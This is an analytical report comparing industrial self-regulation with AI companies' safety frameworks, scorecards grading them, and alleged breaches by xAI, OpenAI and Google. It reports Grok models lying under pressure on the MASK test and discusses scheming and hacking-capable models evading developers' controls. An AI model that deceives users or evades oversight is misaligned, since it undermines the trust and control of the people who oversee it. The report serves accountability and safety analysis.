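In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) looked for this behaviour in national records of elderly Medicare patients from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, using a patient's hospital spending in the previous year as a rough measure of illness. After the report cards, bypass patients in the two states were about 4% to 5% less ill by that measure than expected from the trend elsewhere. There was no such shift among heart-attack patients, whom hospitals can't easily turn away. The share of heart-attack patients who had bypass surgery rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, against an average of 13.1%, but the whole increase was among the healthier ones.

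Very ill patients became more likely to reach teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. But overall, costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Several earlier studies of New York had found large improvements in care. Dranove and colleagues object that these studies counted only patients who had the operation, so they would have missed anyone a surgeon refused. In one survey, 63% of cardiac surgeons admitted that the report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates. The study by Dranove and colleagues has weaknesses too, because only two states had these report cards and some other change in cardiac care there could have affected the results. Its data also end within a few years of the report cards' publication, perhaps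 before slower improvements could appear.

### When firms follow through

These cases differ in how much outside pressure there was, which *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied directly. It examined which American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act followed through on commitments to police themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators were watching them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can build on a firm's willingness to behave well but cannot replace enforcement. The facilities chose whether to commit, so some of the pattern may reflect the kind of firm that volunteers.

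Customers can sometimes pressure firms to comply with voluntary standards. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that Chinese firms certified to an international management standard chose how fully to comply with it based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

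| Programme | Standard measure | Independent check | Audience able to act | Cost of doing badly | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No; firms set their own targets | None required | Weak; members were hard to tell apart | No expulsions | Members improved no faster than others |
| Los Angeles grades | Yes | County inspectors | Diners | Lost revenue; closure in the worst cases | Higher scores; effect on illness doubtful |
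| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes | Limited; plants report their own figures | Investors, neighbours, regulators | Bad publicity | Large reported fall, partly real |
| Surgery report cards | Yes | State agencies | Patients and referring doctors | Lost patients and reputation | Large changes, some of them harmful |

Four programmes are too few to separate the effects of these features, especially as the features tend to occur together. Still, the only programme for which researchers found no benefit was the one that lacked all of them. King reaches a similar view in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), writing that effective programmes rely on impartial evaluation of members and on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

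The surgery report cards had a standard measure, independent publication and an audience that cared. Surgeons responded strongly, but partly by choosing easier patients. These features make an organisation respond to the measure, but they don't guarantee that the response helps anyone. That depends on how hard it is to improve the measure without improving what it is meant to track.

### How AI safety frameworks compare

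When it comes to standard measures, safety frameworks look more like Responsible Care than like restaurant grades. Each company writes its own capability thresholds and chooses most of its own tests, so a reader cannot compare two companies' results the way a diner can compare an A with a B.

Independent inspection is also much weaker for AI companies. Los Angeles restaurants get two or three unannounced inspections a year, and the county carried out about 75,000 in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project. AI companies judge their own models and choose what outside reviewers see. The cluster of restaurants at exactly 90 suggests that county inspectors rounded up scores even though they had no stake in the restaurants. Employees judging whether their own company's model falls just short of a threshold will probably feel a stronger pull toward the favorable answer.

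The audience for a framework also has less reason to act than a diner does. Leslie warned against applying the restaurant lesson everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that a health insurer's customers want different things, so one grade would not mean the same to all of them, and that the insurer might start working towards the grade. The customers in Christmann and Taylor's study may be a better model for AI. A bank or government department that buys an AI system could demand evidence that the developer follows its framework, and could take a large contract elsewhere.

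The penalties for companies that fail to keep their commitments used to be almost entirely reputational, as in Responsible Care, but that is changing as California and other jurisdictions write frameworks into law. Short and Toffel's results suggest that companies would be more likely to honour even their voluntary commitments if a regulator monitored them closely. The results also suggest that a regulator should start with the companies that have the worst records, since their promises are the least reliable.

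The most serious limit of the analogy is that the harms in safety frameworks are catastrophic and rare. Los Angeles had between 309 and 431 hospital admissions a year for foodborne illness by Jin and Leslie's count, and two teams of researchers still disagree about whether restaurant grades reduced them. An AI-assisted pandemic has never happened, so researchers can't measure whether disclosure makes one less likely. They can measure whether companies run the tests or install the filters they promised, but they will have to argue separately that these steps make a catastrophe less likely.

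Nuclear power is a better match in this respect. After the accident at Three Mile Island, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect their plants. King and Lenox cite the political scientist Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Rees also pointed out that there were few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the institute was backed by a government regulator, which he called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and one of those cases ended in a shutdown. AI also has few companies at the frontier, but they compete fiercely, and no public agency has a comparable history of inspecting them.

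There are so few AI companies that statistical comparison is nearly impossible, but a specialist can read all twelve frameworks, whereas nobody could follow 1,500 chemical firms. The small number also gives each company some reason to care how its rivals behave, because one company's disaster would damage the others' reputations. King and Lenox found that large and well-known chemical firms were the most likely to join Responsible Care, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

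AI tests also change much faster than hygiene inspections or lists of chemicals, which makes progress hard to follow. In Los Angeles, a change in the scoring rules in July 1997 raised the average restaurant's score by about 8 points, nearly twice the effect that Jin and Leslie later attributed to the grades. They could separate the two effects because they knew the dates and had thousands of inspections from before and after. An AI company may change its tests, its safeguards and the model all at once, and outsiders then can't tell which change produced a better result. The EPA faced a milder version of this problem when the Toxics Release Inventory's list of chemicals roughly doubled in 1995, and it continued to publish totals for the original list. AI companies could likewise keep running some old tests alongside the new ones, although a test that every new model passes soon stops being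 informative.

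## Scoring the frameworks and the companies' record

Several organisations have graded AI companies using only public documents. The simplest check is whether a company that promised a framework has published one. By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments had published a framework by December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu were among those that had not.

It is harder to judge how much the published frameworks promise. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded how firmly each company committed to halting and gave none more than 50%. xAI, for example, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". That leaves xAI to decide which risks are unjustifiable and whether to act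 on them.

### Grading the text

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" earns a lower score than a firm commitment such as "we will".

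OpenAI's score shows how strict the marking is. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or badly hurt, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is more specific than most definitions. But to meet the criterion, a company must state the maximum risk it will accept in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI gets 10% because it never says what probability of such harm it would accept.

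Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and OpenAI was second with 33%. Cohere scored lowest, with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. There were some criteria that almost no framework met.

| What the criterion asks for | Result |
|---|---|
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | All twelve score 0% |
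| A process for finding kinds of risk that nobody has foreseen | Nine score 0%; none scores above 10% |
| A maximum acceptable risk, in terms of severity and probability | None scores above 10% |
| A measurable target for safeguards against misuse, such as how often attempts to get round them succeed | None scores above 10% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | Best score 30%; median 6% |
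| Internal audit of risk management | Best score 50%; seven score 0% |
| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic scores 75%; no other company scores above 25% |

A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company is careless. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational, and nuclear operators had decades to develop the practices behind them. To see how much was already feasible, the researchers combined the best scores that any company had earned on each criterion. A company that copied the best-scoring passage for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. The researchers suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, while good methods for analysing AI risk may not exist yet.

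The 54% may overstate what is practical at the frontier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising annual external audits. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company with less capable models may face less pressure to act on its promises, which makes ambitious ones easier to publish. G42, which came third overall, also had help from SaferAI in writing its framework, as the study discloses.

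Stelling and colleagues' main conclusion is that the frameworks work better as tools for experimentation than for accountability. A company that is still learning how to manage new risks has good reason to write "as appropriate" and to leave the details of its safeguards open until it knows what its models can do. But this vagueness makes it hard for outsiders to predict what the company will do or to show afterwards that it broke a commitment. Stelling and colleagues don't say which purpose a framework should serve.

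This conclusion is about what a reader can check, so it would hold even if every company behaved impeccably. The overall percentages are a rougher guide because they also include criteria with little bearing on whether anyone could catch a broken promise, such as whether a company's leaders set the right tone. A regulator who wanted enforceable promises would learn more from the individual criteria than from the ranking.

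### Grading the record

Companies had made public promises about AI safety before the first framework. In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous flaws, protecting model weights, paying outsiders who report weaknesses, and publishing safety reports.

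Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the companies had kept these commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately answered all 480 questions across the companies and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments themselves, which include promises as broad as "protecting children".

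The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. The first group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months, and Wang and colleagues think a more likely explanation is that the commitments already suited the early signatories' businesses better. If so, a high score doesn't show that signing changed what a company did. For instance, all sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway.

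Security of model weights had the lowest average. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 23% in another, apparently because it counts Palantir as 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Ten other companies scored zero. Their security was not necessarily poor, because a company may withhold details of its defences to avoid helping thieves. Still, at least one company had published something on each of the three questions about security, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

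The next-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse here, because a reward only works if people know about it. Yet eight companies had no public sign of a scheme that covered their AI systems. Salesforce claimed credit for its existing reward programme, but Wang and colleagues gave it no point because the company did not say that the programme included AI.

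The commitment to watermarking, which means marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them, has the highest average score, 92%. This average is also the least meaningful, because companies that made no sound or image generators passed automatically.

Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A zero on any of the others therefore means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise, though it may have done so in private. They recommend that future commitments define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report on it, including whether they did anything they would not have done without the commitment.

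The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they came with a deadline. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen original signatories when the deadline passed in February 2025. Ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Six received an F, and Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-. The Midas Project also found vague and incomplete risk thresholds in the policies that companies had published, including OpenAI's and Microsoft's.

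### A panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades frameworks and conduct together. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades. The grading scale used absolute standards, but each expert could decide how to weigh the evidence within an area.

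| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety frameworks only, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

Some of these changes are too small to mean much. OpenAI dropped a grade by scoring 2.28, just short of the 2.30 that would have earned it a C+. Two or three experts marking it one step higher in a single area would probably have closed the gap. The institute had also added a member to the panel and headings for safety incidents and military use to the evidence. OpenAI has improved slightly over a longer period. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) for summer 2025 gave it 2.10. Anthropic barely moved over the same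 year, from 2.64 to 2.66.

xAI's decline is harder to dismiss, because its score fell by almost half in a year, from 1.23 to 0.65. The panel found large gaps in its testing for dangerous capabilities, including no data on whether its models could automate AI research. It also failed xAI on current harms, citing reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors.

The institute judged that the frameworks have "weak teeth". Several companies had published fuller versions as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, but the panel still found too few numerical thresholds and too little independent auditing. It was often unclear who had the authority to stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its internal safety advisory group. Google DeepMind doesn't make clear which body, if any, could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes. The panel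 also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier pledges to pause.

This agrees closely with what Stelling and colleagues found, but the two findings are not independent, because the institute took its headings for judging frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. The Midas Project's complaint about vague thresholds gives some separate support.

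Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two of the four companies without a framework, each got a D- in this area rather than an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams. The institute gives its experts a summary of Chinese regulation because Chinese companies have less reason to publish voluntary promises when the government sets many of the rules.

### One company, six results

Anthropic appears in all of these studies and in two other scorecards. AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, scores what companies do to prevent extreme risks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores how much companies disclose about their models, including their training data.

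| Scorer | What it grades | Who the graders are | Anthropic's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | The wording of the framework | Staff of a risk-management nonprofit | 34%, first of 12 |
| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of promised actions | University researchers | 80%, second of 16 |
| The Midas Project | Whether a promised policy exists, and its quality | A watchdog group | B-, the highest grade |
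| AI Lab Watch | Practices against extreme risks | One researcher | 27%, first of 7 |
| Future of Life Institute | Frameworks, conduct and strategy | Seven outside experts | C+, first of 9 |
| Stanford CRFM | Disclosure about models | University researchers | Second of the six companies scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025 |

Anthropic gets 80% from one group and 34% from another, mainly because the two groups apply different standards. On the security of model weights, Wang and colleagues asked three simple questions and gave Anthropic 67% because it had published enough to pass two of them. Stelling and colleagues gave it 40% on much the same subject because they wanted detailed measures for each level of danger. Anthropic's policy detailed the measures for the lower level but gave only broad outcomes for the higher one.

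AI Lab Watch is stricter still on some points, because it rates companies' readiness for dangers that lie mostly in the future. Anthropic scores 68% for supporting safety research but only 3% for preventing scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. No company scores above 8% on scheming, which makes up about a fifth of the total score.

The institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B-, while an earlier version got 34% from another group of graders who used the same SaferAI headings. The better-sounding grade doesn't show that the framework improved, because an expert's letter grade has no fixed relation to a percentage built up from 65 criteria. By most accounts, the framework lost its strongest commitment between the two versions.

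Anthropic ranks first or second in every assessment, so its rank is more reliable than any of its scores. The scorers broadly agree that it has done more than its competitors but disagree about how close it comes to doing enough. Some other companies' ranks depend more on the scorer. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% against 20%, while AI Lab Watch gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 21%. Meta's framework describes its threat scenarios more explicitly and with fewer hedges, which raises its score when only the text is assessed. Google DeepMind does much better than Meta when scorers also count safety research and tests.

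### Silence, wording and weights

All these scorers depend on what companies choose to publish. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say so gets the same zero from Wang and colleagues as one that leaves them exposed. The Future of Life Institute doesn't try to grade that kind of security, because companies rarely disclose it. It also says it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official reports are true.

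A framework can earn marks for good wording. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50% for the tone set by its leaders, partly because its framework says the company "seriously considers safety and security". The institute's panel, which assessed the whole company, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. xAI's framework also earned 75% for promising to protect whistleblowers, but the panel gave the company an F for governance and accountability.

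A detailed promise may also be a bad one. Stelling and colleagues note that a company could score well for defining a threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would not reach it. It could also promise an external audit and then hire an auditor without the necessary expertise. Their method would miss both problems because it checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good.

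The choice of weights can decide who comes first. SaferAI gives its four groups of criteria equal weight, and Anthropic leads on treatment and governance while OpenAI leads on identification and analysis. If governance counted half as much as each of the others, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 32%. The effect is larger in AI Lab Watch's scores. If only the three categories of scheming, planning and preparation for extreme security threats counted, with their relative weights unchanged, Google DeepMind would score about 10% and Anthropic about 5%. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong, since people disagree about where the danger lies.

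Most of the graders also start from the view that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several members of its panel share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given less weight to planning for human extinction, where no company scored above a D+. The graders' views matter less for findings that readers can check themselves. Anyone can search the twelve frameworks for a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators, and Stelling and colleagues published the reasoning behind all 780 of their scores so that readers can dispute them.

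### Whether scores change anything

There is little evidence that a low score has made a company safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had answered the latest questionnaire, whereas at first there was almost no interest. Tegmark has an obvious interest in saying so, and a company can answer a questionnaire without changing its safeguards. xAI answered earlier questionnaires but not the latest one.

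xAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both scored lower as a result. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind made some of its thresholds less precise. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies knew or cared about the scores, but one would expect the opposite changes if they were competing for higher ones.

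Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessment can still encourage improvement by affecting a company's reputation. Their support is thin. None of the four works they cite is about AI companies, and one, evidently cited by mistake, is a study of contraceptive use among adolescents in Nigeria.

An older index offers somewhat better evidence. Since 2015, Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on how they treat users' rights. Wang and colleagues describe a study by Kogen, who reviewed the organisation's internal documents on its 2018 index and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the index gave campaigners clear and newsworthy information they could use. A scorecard for AI companies could have its main effect in a similar way, by giving legislators or journalists something specific to ask about.

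Stanford's index gives mixed evidence about the effect of repeated scoring. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Anthropic rose from fifth to second, while Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. A company can drop in a ranking just because others improve, so their fall doesn't prove that Meta and OpenAI became more secretive.

Few companies have responded publicly. Mistral, which came last in the Future of Life Institute's index, told Axios that the method penalises developers like itself that release their model weights for anyone to use. It argued that its customers can add whatever controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a handful of companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a point about some of the headings. One covers whether a company stops customers from removing a model's safeguards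 by further training, and this is very difficult to prevent once the weights are public. But the objection doesn't explain why Mistral lacks the framework it promised in Seoul, since Meta published one while releasing open models.

Anthropic maintains a web page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each, which makes its record easier to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that other companies do the same, though they don't treat the page as proof that Anthropic kept its commitments.

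A company could raise its SaferAI score just by editing its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring may encourage promises made mainly for show. Laws such as SB 53 make such promises riskier, because California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. The study suggests an improvement for each company on every criterion, 780 in all. A later study could count how many of these the companies adopted and check whether the new promises changed their tests or safeguards.

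## Releases said to have broken a framework

Watchdogs and journalists have accused Google, OpenAI and xAI of breaking specific safety promises when they released certain models. Some accusations concern safety documents that were published late or never. OpenAI and Google have each disputed what their framework required, and xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit, arguing that the result was not a serious concern for that type of model. Anthropic's case differs because it removed its commitment to pause instead of releasing a model in spite of it.

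The Midas Project has brought several of these accusations. Its public dashboard, Watchtower, tracks changes to companies' safety policies and apparent violations of them. In the cases Gallagher describes, when a company releases a model, the group compares the published test results and system card with what the framework requires. If something seems to be missing, the group may ask the company about it before publishing an analysis, and none of these steps requires inside access.

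### Safety documents that came late

In 2023 Google and OpenAI promised the White House that they would publish safety reports on significant new models. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card. After journalists noticed, Google replied that the release was experimental, and it published the card in April. That month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told journalists that the model wasn't a frontier model and wouldn't get one.

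Both replies depend on a word that the company gets to define. OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in the same week that it released GPT-4.1. The company similarly promises there to publish test results "for major deployments", and it decides which deployments are major.

xAI set itself a date. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (2025), from February of that year, covered only future models "not currently in development", and the company wrote that it planned to release an updated version "within three months". It had not done so by 14 May, when Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) appeared. In July xAI released Grok 4, again with nothing published about its safety, as reported by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The full framework and a model card for Grok 4 came out on 20 August. Gallagher puts the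 framework six months late, counting from the Seoul deadline in February. By the date in xAI's own draft, it was a little over three months late.

Publishing a report late is the easiest failure to prove, because the dates are public, and it is usually easy to fix. But a report published after a launch can't help anyone object to the launch beforehand.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's full framework contained something rare, a number that a model had to stay below. The number refers to MASK, a public test of whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first put the model in a situation where it has a reason to lie and record its answer. They then ask about the same matter in a separate, neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure.

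xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) allows a model to be deployed only if its dishonesty rate on MASK is "less than 1 out of 2". This limit is generous, since a model could lie on 49% of the questions and still pass. Six days after the framework's date, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives that model's dishonesty rate as 71.9%.

An online critique, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, compared the two documents and pointed out that xAI had not directly acknowledged the violation. In the model card, xAI defends the score but doesn't mention the limit. It says that it built the model for programming and doesn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result does not "currently pose serious concerns". It suggests that the high rate may come partly from safety training that teaches the model to answer any request that has no clearly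 harmful purpose.

This defence is hard to reconcile with a passage a few pages earlier in the card, where xAI says it ran most of the same tests as on Grok 4 because people can use the model for general conversation. Gallagher adds that the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, which acts on files and systems instead of only talking.

xAI could have made a better argument from its own framework. A passage on deployment decisions allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risk that a benchmark identifies. xAI gives the example of a model with dangerous hacking skills that it releases only to trusted defenders. To use this exception for Grok Code Fast 1, xAI would have had to say what the benefits were and why they outweighed the risk. The model card argues only that the risk was low.

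According to the critique that exposed the breach, in the version republished in AI Lab Watch's newsletter, MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". If that is right, the 71.9% result does little to show that the model was unsafe, though it is still good evidence that xAI didn't treat its own limit as binding.

xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) strengthens the case. It covers a later, general-purpose model, so the programming excuse doesn't apply. The model lied on 47% of the questions when it reasoned before answering and on 63% when it didn't. This card doesn't mention the limit either.

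The Grok 4 Fast card also conflicts with xAI's statement in the framework that it instructs its models not to deceive users. In one passage of the card, xAI reports giving Grok 4 Fast such an instruction. But in another, it reports that the deployed instructions contained nothing explicit about deception, and that adding a line about truthfulness would cut the rates to 21% and 54%. The model without reasoning would still have been over the limit.

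| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate on MASK | Under the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Only with reasoning |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Yes |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | Yes, if the tests are comparable |

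The 49% for Grok 4.1 is a dishonesty rate in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), though Gallagher reports it as an honesty rate. It is also so close to the limit that a different set of similar questions could easily have put the model over. MASK has 1,000 questions, and if we treat them as a random sample, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. xAI writes that honesty training lowered the rate at which Grok 4.1 lies, but both of its scores are worse than Grok 4's.

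xAI kept the limit for a while. It appears unchanged in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with SB 53. The much better score in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) comes from "a modified version" of MASK, and the card doesn't explain the modification. A reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the test.

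By 30 June 2026 xAI had removed the limit. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), the company promises to release a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It gives no numerical threshold, so nobody can now show that a Grok model is over the limit. The new text closely follows the European Union's Code of Practice, so the change may have had nothing to do with the criticism.

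### Which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and use of serious software flaws.

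A table in the framework lists the safeguards for each level. It requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if OpenAI puts a model rated High in cybersecurity into "large-scale internal deployment". The concern is that a model skilled at hacking could get round the controls OpenAI places on it when its own staff use it. The requirement therefore applies to OpenAI's internal use of the model, although the public release brought the matter to light.

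OpenAI was already using GPT-5.3-Codex internally and monitoring that use, but only after the fact. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that such monitoring can't prevent harm in the way required by a Safeguards Report on internal deployment, the document in which the company argues that its protections are good enough. In a note, OpenAI calls the framework's wording "ambiguous" and says it meant to require these safeguards only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

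The Midas Project compared the card with the framework and alleged within days that OpenAI had broken its own rules and therefore SB 53. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was "confident in our compliance" and that substitute tests and internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no long-range autonomy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him, according to Gallagher.

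The critics read the sentence literally. It contains no condition about autonomy, and neither do the other safeguards listed beside it. OpenAI's reading relies on the neighbouring column, which explains the risks the safeguards address. In that column, the description of a model evading OpenAI's controls begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". If only an autonomous model could do this, it makes some sense to require the safeguards only for autonomous models.

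At least one outside reader found the text unclear before anyone had a stake in its meaning. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, describes High cyber capability as "probably" the one clear trigger for misalignment safeguards, but elsewhere suggests that long-range autonomy "may be the crucial capability". So OpenAI didn't invent the ambiguity in February 2026, though it had ten months to fix it.

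Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. A separate table on long-range autonomy lists requiring a safeguards report on misalignment as a response to autonomous models that are High in any category. This would already cover an autonomous model that was High in cybersecurity, so on OpenAI's reading the disputed sentence would add very little. On the critics' reading, the sentence extends the requirement to models that are High in cybersecurity but not autonomous. OpenAI could respond that the table lists only "potential" responses and that the disputed sentence makes one of them firm. The critics' reading still seems more natural, but the text doesn't rule out OpenAI's.

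OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and this part of the defence is weaker. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps to realise a High-level threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. This is very close to automating an attack from end to end, which is one of the two ways a model can qualify as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI writes that it cannot rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex can automate attacks from end to end.

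The test results are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 80% of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, against 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI took this to suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when the security firm Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, the model solved none of the challenges. OpenAI admits that it has no robust test of long-range autonomy.

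OpenAI thus treated two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It applied the safeguards against misuse as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but did not apply the full safeguards against misalignment when it had no robust evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

The dispute may have mattered less in practice than the argument suggests. One way to meet the misalignment standard, as noted in the April 2025 analysis, is to argue that the model cannot act autonomously. OpenAI could have accepted the critics' reading and made the same argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, but it would have had to do so in a formal safeguards report, where the lack of a good test would have been harder to ignore.

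OpenAI said it would clarify its meaning in future versions of the framework. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked.

### Whether Deep Think was a new model

On 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for harder reasoning problems. According to Gallagher, Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to run a new evaluation when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

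The Midas Project noticed the jump and asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and had concluded that the launch was safe. The following week it brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model. If so, people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited tests of the older one.

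The timing makes this plausible, but it is still an inference by the group that made the accusation, and only Google knows which model was running.

The dispute over whether the underlying model was the same may also matter less than it seems. The promise, as Gallagher quotes it, covers updates, so a large enough improvement would require new evaluations either way. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% looks large enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the higher score comes from a special reasoning mode and the lower one from the ordinary model. The previous version of Deep Think would have been a better baseline, but Google didn't make that argument in the replies Gallagher reports.

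Google's second reply, if true, largely answers the charge. Google says it evaluated the update, and a promise to evaluate does not require publishing the evaluation. Outsiders could not check this at launch because they had neither the results nor a description of the tests. A breach is harder to establish here than in any of the other episodes.

### What public documents can reveal

In each case, outsiders compared a public promise with another public document, or with the place where a document should have been.

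| Episode | Type of case | The promise | What outsiders compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late disclosure | White House commitments | A launch without a model card |
| GPT-4.1 | Missing disclosure | White House commitments | A launch without a system card |
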